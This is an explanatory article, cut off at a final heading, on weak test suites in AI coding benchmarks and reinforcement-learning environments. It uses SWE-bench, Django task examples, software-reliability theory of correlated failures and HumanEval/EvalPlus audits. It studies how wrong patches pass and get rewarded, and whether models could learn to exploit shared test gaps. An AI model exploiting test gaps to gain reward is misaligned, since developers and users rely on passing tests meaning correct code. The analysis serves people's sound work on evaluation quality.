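# Weak test suites as a shared flaw in coding environments for reinforcement learning

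## What does it mean for a coding environment to have weak tests?

A coding environment is a programming task packaged with the code and tools a language model needs to attempt it, and tests that score the attempt automatically. AI developers use coding environments as benchmarks to measure how well a model programs, and as training material, where the score is used to update the model. The tests that an attempt must pass to count as successful are called the test suite. Each test is a small program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's writer expected.

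A test suite is weak when a wrong or incomplete program can pass it. Nearly every suite is weak to some degree, because tests try only a few inputs and real programs can receive endlessly many. Human teams cope because tests are only one of their checks, and a colleague usually reads the change as well. An automatic score is assigned without that review.

Three claims about weak tests are easy to confuse: that they are common, that separately built environments are weak in the same way, and that models learn to exploit the weakness. Weak tests could be common without being weak in the same way, because a thousand suites could each miss a different kind of error. Even if the suites share a weakness, a model might train on them for months without learning to exploit it.

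### How a passing test changes a model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. For programming agents, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the usual loop. The model receives an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request, together with a repository, the full code of some software project. It then works much as a programmer would, opening files, editing code and running tests of its own. When it stops, the training software collects its edits as a patch, a list of lines to add and remove, and runs a hidden test suite on the patched code. If o₁, o₂ and so on up to oₘ stand for the results of the m tests, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the reward is their product:

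R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

A single failure makes the whole reward zero. *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes another training project for such agents, uses the same all-or-nothing rule.

The algorithm changes the model by comparing the rewards of different attempts at the same issue. The model attempts each issue several times, and Xu and colleagues credit each attempt with its own reward minus the average reward of the others. If two attempts out of eight pass, each of the two gets a credit of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each of the six failures gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in attempts with positive credit more likely and those in attempts with negative credit less likely. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the issue.

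If one of the two passing patches is wrong, it still gets a credit of 0.86, the same as the correct one, because the tests are the only check on a patch. If the wrong patch is the only one to pass, its credit rises to 1, and training favours it over all seven failures, some of which may be nearly right.

A finer-grained reward does not obviously help. Xu and colleagues propose one that gives partial credit and puts more weight on tests that more of the patches fail, with no weight on a test that every patch passes. Because this reward can only weight tests that are in the suite, it still does not penalize a mistake that the suite misses.

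### Where the tests come from

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the recipe that most environments for repository-scale programming follow. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (changes that developers propose to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had merged, that resolved an issue and that edited the project's test files. They then split each pull request in two by file name, so that the edits to test files became the test patch and the rest became the gold patch, which serves as the reference fix.

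Jimenez and colleagues next filtered the tasks by running each one's tests before and after applying the gold patch. A test that fails before the patch and passes after it is called a fail-to-pass test, and is meant to show that the requested change was made. A test that passes both times is called a pass-to-pass test, and checks that existing behavior still works. They dropped tasks that had no fail-to-pass tests or that would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks.

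The model starts from the issue text and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model does not see the tests and solves the task only if all of them pass. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which presents a later benchmark of the same kind, describes scoring as comparing the test results with a list of which tests should go from failing to passing and which should keep passing.

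Jimenez and colleagues report that only 40% of SWE-bench tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. In the other 60%, only one test can show that the issue is fixed, because the unfixed code already passes the pass-to-pass tests. The average task has 120.8 tests, of which 9.1 are fail-to-pass, but a single task with 1,633 fail-to-pass tests pulls that mean up.

SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, added human review. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports that software engineers removed tasks with underspecified issues or overly restrictive tests. Both faults lower a good model's score. The reviewers were not screening for tests that let a bad patch pass.

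### A missing conversion in Django

One task from SWE-bench Verified shows how a wrong patch gets through. Its label is django-10973, after Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. Django has a command that opens a session with the site's database. For PostgreSQL, a common database system, the command starts a separate program called psql and has to hand it the password. The old code did this by writing the password to a temporary file. Bowring, in *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, a ticket of three sentences, asked for something simpler: start psql with a newer Python function, subprocess.run, and pass the password in an environment variable named PGPASSWORD. (An environment variable is a named piece of text that one program hands to another when starting it.)

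The gold patch is the change that the project merged, Django's *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client*. The lines that matter here are these:

```python
subprocess_env = os.environ.copy()
if passwd:
    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

The call to `str` turns the password into text if it is not text already, because Python refuses to start a program when the value of an environment variable is not text. A site owner who writes the password 123456 in the settings without quotation marks has supplied a number.

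The tests in the same commit never start psql. They replace subprocess.run with a stand-in that records the value of PGPASSWORD, then compare that value with the expected password. The passwords they try are all text, including "somepassword", "some:password" and "sésame".

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found 25 patches by AI agents that leave out the conversion and assign `passwd` as it stands. All 25 passed. One came from the agent that then topped the benchmark's public ranking. To expose the fault, Yu and colleagues fed in a whole number as the password. With Django's own test helper, such a check fits on one line:

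```python
self.assertEqual(self._run_it({'password': 123456})[1], '123456')
```

The gold patch passes the test because it records the text "123456", while the 25 patches fail because they record the number. Without the comparison at the end, this error would go unnoticed, because the stand-in starts no program and so a number in the wrong place doesn't cause a crash.

The 25 patches are wrong only by comparison with the gold patch, on passwords that are numbers, which a user could plausibly supply. Bowring's ticket does not mention such passwords, and the code it was meant to replace could not handle them either, because it called a text-only operation on the password. The patches therefore do what Bowring asked and break nothing that used to work. A strict reader could object that the one-line test checks for something that was never stated in the task. The case illustrates the mechanism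 clearly, but the harm is rather mild.

The issue in django-16527 was that the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages appeared for users with permission to change records, when it should have depended on permission to add them. One agent's patch required both permissions. This directly contradicts the request, but the patch passed because no test covered a user who could add records but not change them.

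### The errors a suite can make

A false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept, like the patch for the "Save as new" button, and a false negative is a correct program that the tests reject. OpenAI gives an example of a false negative from pylint-4551, a task about a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the original developer created but the issue never mentions. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before any checks run. Tests of this kind are over-strict. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tasks whose tests call newly invented functions, but they evidently missed this one.

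The same test suite can reject some correct programs (false negatives) and accept some incorrect ones (false positives), and the two errors do not cancel out. The suite's slack is the set of wrong behaviours found among its false positives.

Weak tests usually allow more mistakes than the one that exposes them. In django-10973, the gold patch also passes the option `check=True`, which makes Python raise an error if psql fails, as the old code did. But the stand-in used in the tests ignores this option and always reports success, so a patch that left it out would also pass, and database failures would no longer raise an error. Unlike the numeric-password case, this would clearly be a regression.

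Yu and colleagues trace false positives to two kinds of weakness. One is the coverage gap, where the tests never run the affected code. If every test in the Django file had left out the password, the line under `if passwd:` would never have run, and a patch could have passed with the wrong code there. Coverage gaps are fairly easy to find because standard tools list the lines that a test run executes.

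The Django tests do run that line, and a coverage tool would mark it as covered. Their weakness is the other kind, the semantic blind spot, in which the faulty code runs but the tests do not examine its behaviour closely enough to reveal the fault. This can happen because a test checks too little of the result, or because right and wrong code agree on the input it uses. The passwords are an example of the second cause. When a password is already text, `passwd` and `str(passwd)` are the same value, so no comparison, however strict, could tell the two patches apart. The numeric password does distinguish them. Similarly, the tests would need a case in which psql fails to show the effect of `check=True`.

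Django's developers had written `str(passwd)` themselves and wanted to know that their own change worked, so their tests weren't careless. The recipe reuses such tests to judge other patches. But Yu and colleagues point out that tests in a pull request exist to verify one particular patch, whereas a benchmark needs tests that separate every correct patch from every incorrect one.

### Why this is not noise

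A test suite's mistakes do not average out over many attempts as random measurement noise can, for reasons Zhang (2026) explains in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Studies of noisy rewards typically flip the verdict at random, independently for each attempt. Zhang cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which training tolerated up to 15% of such noise with little loss.

If 15% of verdicts flip at random, a correct program earns an average reward of 0.85 over many attempts and a wrong one earns 0.15. The random errors weaken the signal, but the correct program still earns more on average, and more attempts make the difference clearer. But a patch for django-10973 without the conversion earns 1 every time, just as the gold patch does, so more attempts never reveal a difference between them.

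Natural false positives, as Zhang calls them, are wrong programs that pass because the tests are incomplete, without tampering or special-casing the test inputs. They look like honest attempts. The errors persist on particular tasks and consistently reward wrong code. Over-strict tests are just as persistent, but they withhold reward from correct code. Whether persistently rewarding wrong code does much damage in training is a separate empirical question, and Zhang found little average effect in experiments on small models.

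Some faults in a coding environment behave more like noise. *SWE-Master* reports that the isolated software containers in which attempts run occasionally fail to start because of hardware or storage trouble. Its training system detects those failures and excludes the affected attempts from the calculation. A false positive cannot be filtered out this way, because the log shows an ordinary pass and rerunning the same tests on the same patch produces another one.

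## When is a weakness correlated across environments, and not merely common?

A patch for django-10973 that leaves out the type conversion will pass the tests every time. But a model trains on many tasks, often thousands, and what it learns from this one depends on the rest. If the other test suites catch missing conversions, the model will lose reward for leaving them out much more often than it gains any. The model will never lose reward for the omission if the other suites miss it too.

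Weak tests are common when many suites accept some wrong programs. They are correlated when separately built environments have the same kind of gap more often than they would if their gaps were independent. A model can exploit a gap when it sometimes writes the wrong program that the gap lets through. The frequency matters because the training algorithm only adjusts the likelihood of actions that the model took. If a model makes an error in one attempt out of a hundred, a set of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing it. If the model makes the error once in a million attempts, the chance is under one in 100,000, and the model gets practically no reward from the gap.

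In the 1980s, software reliability engineers developed a theory of correlated failure for programs that fail on the same input. The theory also applies to test suites that miss the same error, though with one serious difficulty.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

N-version programming is a method for making critical software safer. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and acts on the majority's output. The usual reliability estimate assumes that the versions fail independently, so if each of two versions fails on one input in a thousand, both should fail on only one in a million.

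Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

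Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would lead to only about 126 shared failures, roughly 100 standard deviations below the observed count. Having the same teachers does not explain the excess, because every common fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

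One of the shared faults was in the check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer checked only for 0°. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. The fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another because the surrounding code differed, but whenever the second version failed, the first did too.

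Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from a single application and might not extend to others. Later results are mixed. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which better training and stable specifications drastically reduced shared failures. But in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs good enough to test. Out of a million inputs, there were 429 on which at least two programs failed, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle that runs through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using different agents did not reliably help. Of the 158 pairs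 of programs from different agents in which both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. This is good evidence about agents but adds little about other problems, because the experiment reused the same specification.

### Why separate work produces shared misses

The standard explanation comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their model starts from the observation that some inputs are harder to handle than others. For test suites, let b be a wrong behaviour and let t(b) be the chance that a randomly drawn suite misses it. If two suites are independent draws, the chance that both miss b is t(b) × t(b). Averaging over all the wrong behaviours gives

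E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

where E means the average over behaviours and Var(t) is the variance, a measure of how much t differs from one behaviour to the next. The first term on the right is the overlap one would expect from independent misses. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all behaviours are equally easy to miss. So there is extra overlap whenever some errors are easier to miss than others, even if the people who wrote the suites never met.

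Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Suppose each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin then lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the coins were independent. Seeing one coin land tails is weak evidence that the second condition holds, which makes tails more likely for the other coin. Similarly, finding a gap in one test suite is evidence that people tend to overlook the missed behaviour.

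Some correlation between test suites is almost certain, because suites can be expected to miss some errors more often than others. For example, they should miss a crash on an empty file more often than a wrong answer to the example in the bug report. Saying that weaknesses are correlated therefore adds little unless we also know how much the miss rate varies from one error to another. A low average miss rate does not show that this variance is too small to matter. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, a program fails on only two inputs in 10,000 on average. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions.

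*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same algebra to methods of finding faults, a case close to that of test suites. It uses measurements from an earlier experiment in which students trained in railway signalling searched two programs, each with eight planted faults. Thirty-six students tested the programs and 27 read the code. The share of testers who missed a fault ranged from 8% for the easiest to 94% for the hardest, with an average of 48%. If misses were independent, two testers would both miss 23% of the faults. The measured rates imply 31%. The experiment had only sixteen faults and student testers, so the exact figure should not be carried over to coding environments, but the range is wide enough that equal difficulty looks like a poor starting assumption.

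### What an average of 20% can hide

Suppose the average test suite misses 20% of the wrong behaviours it should catch. How much the suites' misses overlap then depends on how those misses are spread.

| How the misses are spread | Two suites both miss a behaviour | Ten suites all miss it | A second suite misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every behaviour escapes 20% of suites | 4% | 0.00001% | 20% |
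| Half the behaviours escape 40% of suites, the rest escape none | 8% | 0.005% | 40% |
| One behaviour in five escapes every suite, the rest escape none | 20% | 20% | 100% |

In the first row, the probability that two suites both miss a behaviour is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In the second, that probability is 0.4 × 0.4 for half the behaviours and zero for the rest, which averages to 8%. In the third, all suites miss the same fifth of the behaviours, however many suites there are.

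These situations look almost the same in an audit that reports only how many suites are weak. If each task has ten possible wrong behaviours, spread as in the table, and the gaps within a suite are independent, the share of suites with at least one gap would be 89% in the first case, 92% in the second and 100% in the third.

These cases have very different effects on training. In the first, any given error fails on four tasks out of five, while in the third, some errors are never penalized on any task. The relevant measure is leak universality, the fraction of tasks on which the same wrong answer passes.

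### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for different methods of development. If suites of type A miss behaviour b with probability t_A(b), and suites of type B miss it with probability t_B(b), then the chance that one of each misses a randomly chosen behaviour is

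E[t_A × t_B] = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same behaviours tend to escape both types. It is negative if A tends to catch what B misses, in which case the two together catch more than independent suites would.

In the railway experiment, for example, only 15% of the students who read the code missed the fault that 94% of the testers missed. Across all sixteen faults, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that two testers would both miss 31% and two readers would both miss 24%. One tester and one reader would both miss 19%, slightly less than the 21% expected if their misses were independent.

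It would be rash to count on negative covariance elsewhere, because Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way at present to justify assuming it in a real application. They also note that variety has to be weighed against quality, because adding a second method that finds different errors but few of them can be worse than applying the better method twice.

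Variety also helps a training set less than it helps a safety system. In the railway case, both methods examine the same program, so a fault has to escape both to go undetected. In training, each patch is tested only by its own task's suite. If A-suites always miss some error and B-suites always catch it, the error still passes on half the tasks in an even mixture, rather than on all of them. Adding more environments of type A does nothing about the errors that nearly all A-suites miss. Environments that all take their tests from merged pull requests may well be of one type in this sense, even if different groups built them.

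### What counts as the same gap

Knight and Leveson's programs all solved one problem, so it was easy to see when two of them failed on the same input. The main difficulty in applying the theory here is that test suites for different tasks check different programs, so their failures can't be compared input by input. For example, a suite for a sorting function could not have the flaw of missing a numeric database password, because the function has no password.

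"The same gap" therefore has to mean the same kind of omission, such as never trying an empty input, and whether a gap counts as correlated depends on how narrowly one defines each kind. The gap in django-10973 could be labeled "never tries a numeric password", but perhaps no other suite in a collection shares that gap, in which case correlation is impossible. It could also be labeled "never tries a setting of an unexpected type", which may apply to many suites. A still broader label, "never tries some unusual input", is true of almost every suite ever written, so correlation is automatic with that label.

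Averaging miss rates within coarse kinds can also hide correlation. Littlewood and colleagues sorted the sixteen railway faults into two classes, according to whether the code used a certain way of labelling train routes. The class averages imply that two testers would both miss 24.5% of the faults, compared with 30.6% when each fault has its own rate. Independence predicts 23.3%, so the grouping hid most of the excess, because it averaged easy and hard faults together.

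For training, a sensible rule is to treat two gaps as the same kind if a single programming habit gets a wrong program through both. Examples of such habits are assuming that a list is never empty and ignoring the possibility that a called program fails. The rule ties the kinds to something a model could learn. Applying it still takes judgement, because how far a model carries a habit from one task to another is an open empirical question. A careful study would report its result with the gaps grouped at two or three levels of detail, to check whether the result holds at each.

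### A measurement that would do it

Before looking at any test suite, the researcher lists the kinds of error to introduce, since a list made afterwards will tend to fit the gaps already found. For each task and each kind of error that applies to it, the researcher introduces one error of that kind into the gold patch. A separate check must confirm that the altered program breaks either a behaviour requested in the issue or one that worked before, so that harmless differences are not counted as gaps. The researcher then runs the task's own suite on the altered program and records whether the program passes. The results form a grid with a row for each task and a column for each kind of error, with blanks where a kind does not apply.

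A ready-made way to compare the rows comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They devised it for pairs of programs that fail some of the same tests, but the arithmetic is the same for pairs of suites that miss some of the same errors. If T kinds of error apply to both tasks, and the two suites miss F₁ and F₂ of them, the overlap expected by chance is

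F₁ × F₂ / T

If two suites each miss eight of 40 kinds, chance alone would produce an average overlap of 1.6, with a standard deviation of about 1. An overlap of four would suggest correlation, and the same excess across hundreds of pairs would be strong evidence of it. Because the formula takes the number of misses as given, two very weak suites do not count as correlated just because they are weak. A simple list of recurring gaps lacks this baseline, so it cannot distinguish correlation from the repetition that is bound to occur among thousands of suites.

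Nogueira and colleagues caution that the formula treats all tests as equally hard to pass, so a few hard ones could account for much of the overlap. They therefore analysed ordinary inputs and edge cases separately. For test suites, unequal difficulty is part of what matters, because a model can benefit from an error that every suite misses, whatever the reason. Fixing the suites does depend on the reason, which one could investigate by comparing pairs of suites from the same repository, pairs from different repositories built by the same recipe, and pairs built by different recipes. If the overlap is just as large between recipes, the errors are hard to catch under any recipe, and mixing recipes will not help much. If the overlap drops sharply between recipes, the recipe is a large part of the problem.

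The grid cannot show which gaps are exploitable. Finding out requires sampling a model's own attempts, without hinting at any error, and counting how often each kind of error appears. Nogueira and colleagues give some reason to expect that the errors models make will overlap with the ones tests miss. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest-style problems and kept the programs that passed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, and on edge cases 72% did. If test suites also tend to omit edge cases, the errors that models share would be among those most likely to be rewarded.

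## How much wrong code did the short-function benchmarks accept?

Researchers first measured how much wrong code passed the tests in benchmarks of short programs, because a person can read all of a short program and judge whether it is correct. Two of these benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, appeared in the summer of 2021 and are still in use.

### Seven tests, or three

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on code from GitHub. Each of HumanEval's 164 problems gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many public problems. The model's function counts as correct if it passes a hidden set of tests, which has 7.7 tests per problem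 on average.

Until then, most researchers had scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that two programs can look very different and do the same thing, and they found that wrong programs often matched the reference better than correct ones did. Running the code was a clear improvement, but each program's score then depended on seven or eight tests.

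Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The measure behind such figures is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it for a problem, one samples n programs, counts the c that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. Since one pass is enough, a large k gives weak tests more opportunities to accept something wrong. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem but, once in a hundred attempts, writes a wrong program that passes. It then gets 1% credit for that problem at k = 1 and 63% at k = 100.

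*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems. Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 problems, each with a one-sentence task, a solution and three tests. The same person wrote the solution and the tests, so a case they forgot in one was likely to be missing from the other. The model sees the three tests in its prompt. The largest model tested, with 137 billion parameters, solved 59.6% of the problems, and its solutions also passed further tests it had not seen, with occasional exceptions.

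One example program in Austin and colleagues' paper is meant to find the smallest missing number in a sorted array, and it passes its three tests. Given the array 0, 0, 1, it returns 3 instead of 2 because it counts up once for every element, including repeats. This is a bug only if the array may contain repeats, which the task does not specify.

### Reading the programs that passed

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, checked by hand how many passing programs were wrong. They were building a system for programming contests and needed a dataset with tests they could trust. They checked HumanEval; APPS, a 2021 collection of 10,000 contest problems; and CodeContests, their own collection, drawn largely from the contest site Codeforces. For each dataset, they took 50 problems whose tests their one-billion-parameter model had passed and examined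 one passing program per problem.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after repair | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

APPS has nearly three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval, yet twice the rate of wrong programs. Its problems are harder, and the model had up to 10,000 attempts at each, compared with 200 for HumanEval and a million for CodeContests. With that many attempts, a small model will sometimes pass the tests by luck on problems it cannot solve. The percentages therefore depend on the model as well as the tests, and a stronger model's passing programs would probably contain fewer errors. Fifty programs is also a small sample. The true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 44% where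 the sample gave 30% (HumanEval), and from 1% to 13% where it gave 4%, but chance cannot explain a fall from 62% to 4%.

To repair CodeContests, Li and colleagues altered existing test inputs to make new ones, for example by raising or lowering a number or swapping characters in a string. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output, adding up to 200 tests per problem. They then removed evaluation problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and those whose tests all had the same answer, which a program that always prints "YES" could pass. Some of the improvement therefore came from dropping badly tested problems.

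The added tests did little to catch slow programs. Of the programs that passed the enlarged suites, 42% gave correct answers but would have exceeded the contest's time or memory limits. This is probably because a slightly altered input is about as long as the original, and exposing a slow program usually takes a long input. Long inputs were already scarce because Codeforces does not display tests in full beyond about 400 characters. Adding more tests made in this way would probably not have closed the gap.

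### How EvalPlus builds a larger suite

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues presented EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra tests for an existing benchmark, and applied it to HumanEval. Problem 58 shows what it can catch. The task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a function that works like this one:

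```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1).intersection(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function sorts the shared elements correctly. Then the last line turns the sorted list into a set, which does not keep its elements in order, and back into a list. Among the original tests are these:

```python
assert common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]) == [2, 3]
assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 4]) == [2, 3, 4]
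assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], []) == []
```

All of them pass because of how Python happens to store small sets. The standard version of Python keeps a small set in eight slots and normally places a whole number by its remainder after division by eight, so numbers from 0 to 7 come out in ascending order. EvalPlus added a test in which both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`. The 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first, so the function returns `[8, 1, 6]`. The original tests run every line of this function, so the gap is a semantic blind spot, like the missing conversion in django-10973.

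EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT to generate test inputs. Each prompt contains the reference solution and a few of the existing test inputs, and requests new ones that are difficult or unusual. Three such prompts produce about 30 seed inputs per problem. A language model is useful because some functions need input with a particular structure, such as a palindrome, which random generation would rarely produce. But the model is too slow and expensive to generate hundreds of inputs for every problem.

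Most of the inputs come from type-aware mutation, which changes an input's value but keeps its type. The program starts with a pool of seed inputs, then repeatedly picks an input from the pool at random, alters it and adds the result to the pool. A whole number goes up or down by one. A string has a part removed, repeated or altered. A list loses or repeats an item, or gets an item that the program has altered by the rule for that item's type. The list `[6, 8]` can become `[6, 9]` or `[6, 8, 8]`, but never a string. Liu and colleagues ran this for up to an hour per problem to get 1,000 more inputs.

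Some of these inputs are invalid for the problem, such as a negative length. For 83 of the 164 problems, Liu and colleagues wrote contracts, which are conditions at the start of a function that any valid input must meet, such as `assert n > 0`. EvalPlus discards inputs that violate the contract, since a correct program may do anything with them. A contract would also have settled whether a numeric password was a fair test in django-10973, but someone would still have had to decide whether the contract should allow one.

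EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the model's program on the same input and compares the outputs, a technique called differential testing. The model's program also fails if it takes more than four times as long as the reference, with a minimum allowance of 200 milliseconds. Because nobody has to work out the expected answers by hand, hundreds of tests per problem are practical, but the tests rely completely on the reference being correct.

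An optional last step shrinks the suite to save time. A greedy algorithm selects tests one at a time until the selection runs the same branches of the code as the full suite, catches the same artificial bugs (made, for instance, by changing "<" to "≤" in the reference), and catches the same wrong programs written by language models. This reduces the suite from 764.1 tests per problem to 16.1.

Liu and colleagues also tried each requirement separately. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 145 programs that passed the original HumanEval tests, and the full set of added tests caught 20 of them. Tests chosen to run the same branches as the full set caught only four of the 20, so coverage gaps account for few of these errors. Tests chosen to catch artificial bugs caught nine. Tests chosen because they caught other models' wrong programs caught 16, although the selection used none of GPT-4's own. This suggests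 that GPT-4 made many of the same mistakes as other, mostly weaker models, though some overlap was to be expected because the selection drew on so many wrong programs.

### What the added tests did to the scores

HumanEval+, the enlarged benchmark, has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. (Liu and colleagues count 9.6 original tests per problem, more than Chen and colleagues do, because four problems check over a hundred random inputs each.) The project later released MBPP+, which adds 105.4 tests per task to the original 3.1, according to Zhang.

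Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and nearly every score fell when they added tests. With one program per problem, GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. For both models, about one in seven of the programs that had passed the original tests failed an added one. The largest loss for any model was about 23% of its original score with one program per problem, and 28.9% with 100 attempts per problem. These models are long out of date, so their scores are now useful only for showing how much wrong code the original tests accepted.

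Estimates of how much wrong code HumanEval accepted vary widely. *AlphaCode*'s 30% came from a small model that had 200 attempts at each problem, which makes lucky passes more likely. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) describes a manual check of one program per problem from each of six models. It found that the tests had accepted 19 wrong programs, about 4% of all those that passed. One of them returned an empty string where the answer should have been "0". Human readers probably overlook some of the errors that hundreds of tests expose, so a figure somewhat above 10% seems the most credible for models of that generation.

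Changes in model rankings also drew attention, but they are less reliable than the fall in scores. The table compares ChatGPT with two openly available models, first on each model's most probable program and then on the average over randomly sampled programs.

| Model | Most likely program: HumanEval | Most likely program: HumanEval+ | Sampled programs: HumanEval | Sampled programs: HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
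| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 71.6% | 67.0% |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that both open models, Phind and WizardCoder, overtake ChatGPT under stricter tests when each model is judged on its most likely program. But WizardCoder leads ChatGPT by only two problems out of 164. On sampled programs, the stricter tests don't change the order, with Phind first and WizardCoder last. This comparison slightly favours the open models, which could use the best of four randomness settings, while ChatGPT had only one. Two other reversals they report, among smaller models, depend on a single problem each. There is better evidence that weak tests inflate some models' scores more than others', since Phind lost seven of its passing programs under the stricter tests and ChatGPT lost 16.

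### When the reference is wrong

Before using HumanEval's reference solutions as an answer key, Liu and colleagues wrote their own and compared the two. They found defects in 18 of the 164 originals. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were very slow. Problem 124 asks whether a date is valid. Its reference solution used this condition to reject impossible days in the four months that have 30 days:

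```python
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the reference's condition rejects any day above 30 in every month, including 31 December 1999. None of the original tests exposed the mistake. If EvalPlus had kept the faulty reference, its new tests would have rejected correct programs for accepting that date and passed programs with the same bug. Rewriting the references removed this error, but the method still cannot detect a mistake that the new reference and a model's program share.

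Some of MBPP's original tests were also wrong. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which evaluates a family of open models, gives the example of a task about whether all the dictionaries in a list are empty. One test input contains `{1,2}`, which in Python is a set, not a dictionary, so it is unclear whether the function should count it. In April 2024 the EvalPlus project removed 21 of the 399 tasks in the first version of MBPP+ because, according to its documentation, their tests had been wrong since the original MBPP. The project told users to expect scores about four percentage points higher after this and other fixes. EvalPlus's update log also records corrections to the reference solutions of three more MBPP+ tasks, and to the contracts, inputs or references of more than a dozen HumanEval+ problems, some more than once.

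A program that fails an added test is thus not necessarily wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed MBPP's tests but failed the extra ones during one model's training runs, and judged 48% to be wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. In the other cases, the extra tests mostly rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, required one output convention or hit a resource limit. The estimate fell from 69% as Zhang refined the rules for excusing a program, so it depends a good deal on judgement. It also gives the most weight to the tasks with the most failures. If every task counts equally, the share of wrong programs is 81%, which suggests that a limited number of tasks with faulty extra tests produced many of the false alarms.

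Zhang reports that the extra tests include none of the original ones on 313 of the 378 MBPP+ tasks and 71 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems. The official score therefore requires a program to pass both sets. In training runs that used only the extra tests, 1.4% of the rewarded programs failed an original test, so a hundred generated tests can still miss an error that three hand-written ones catch.

### From benchmark to reward

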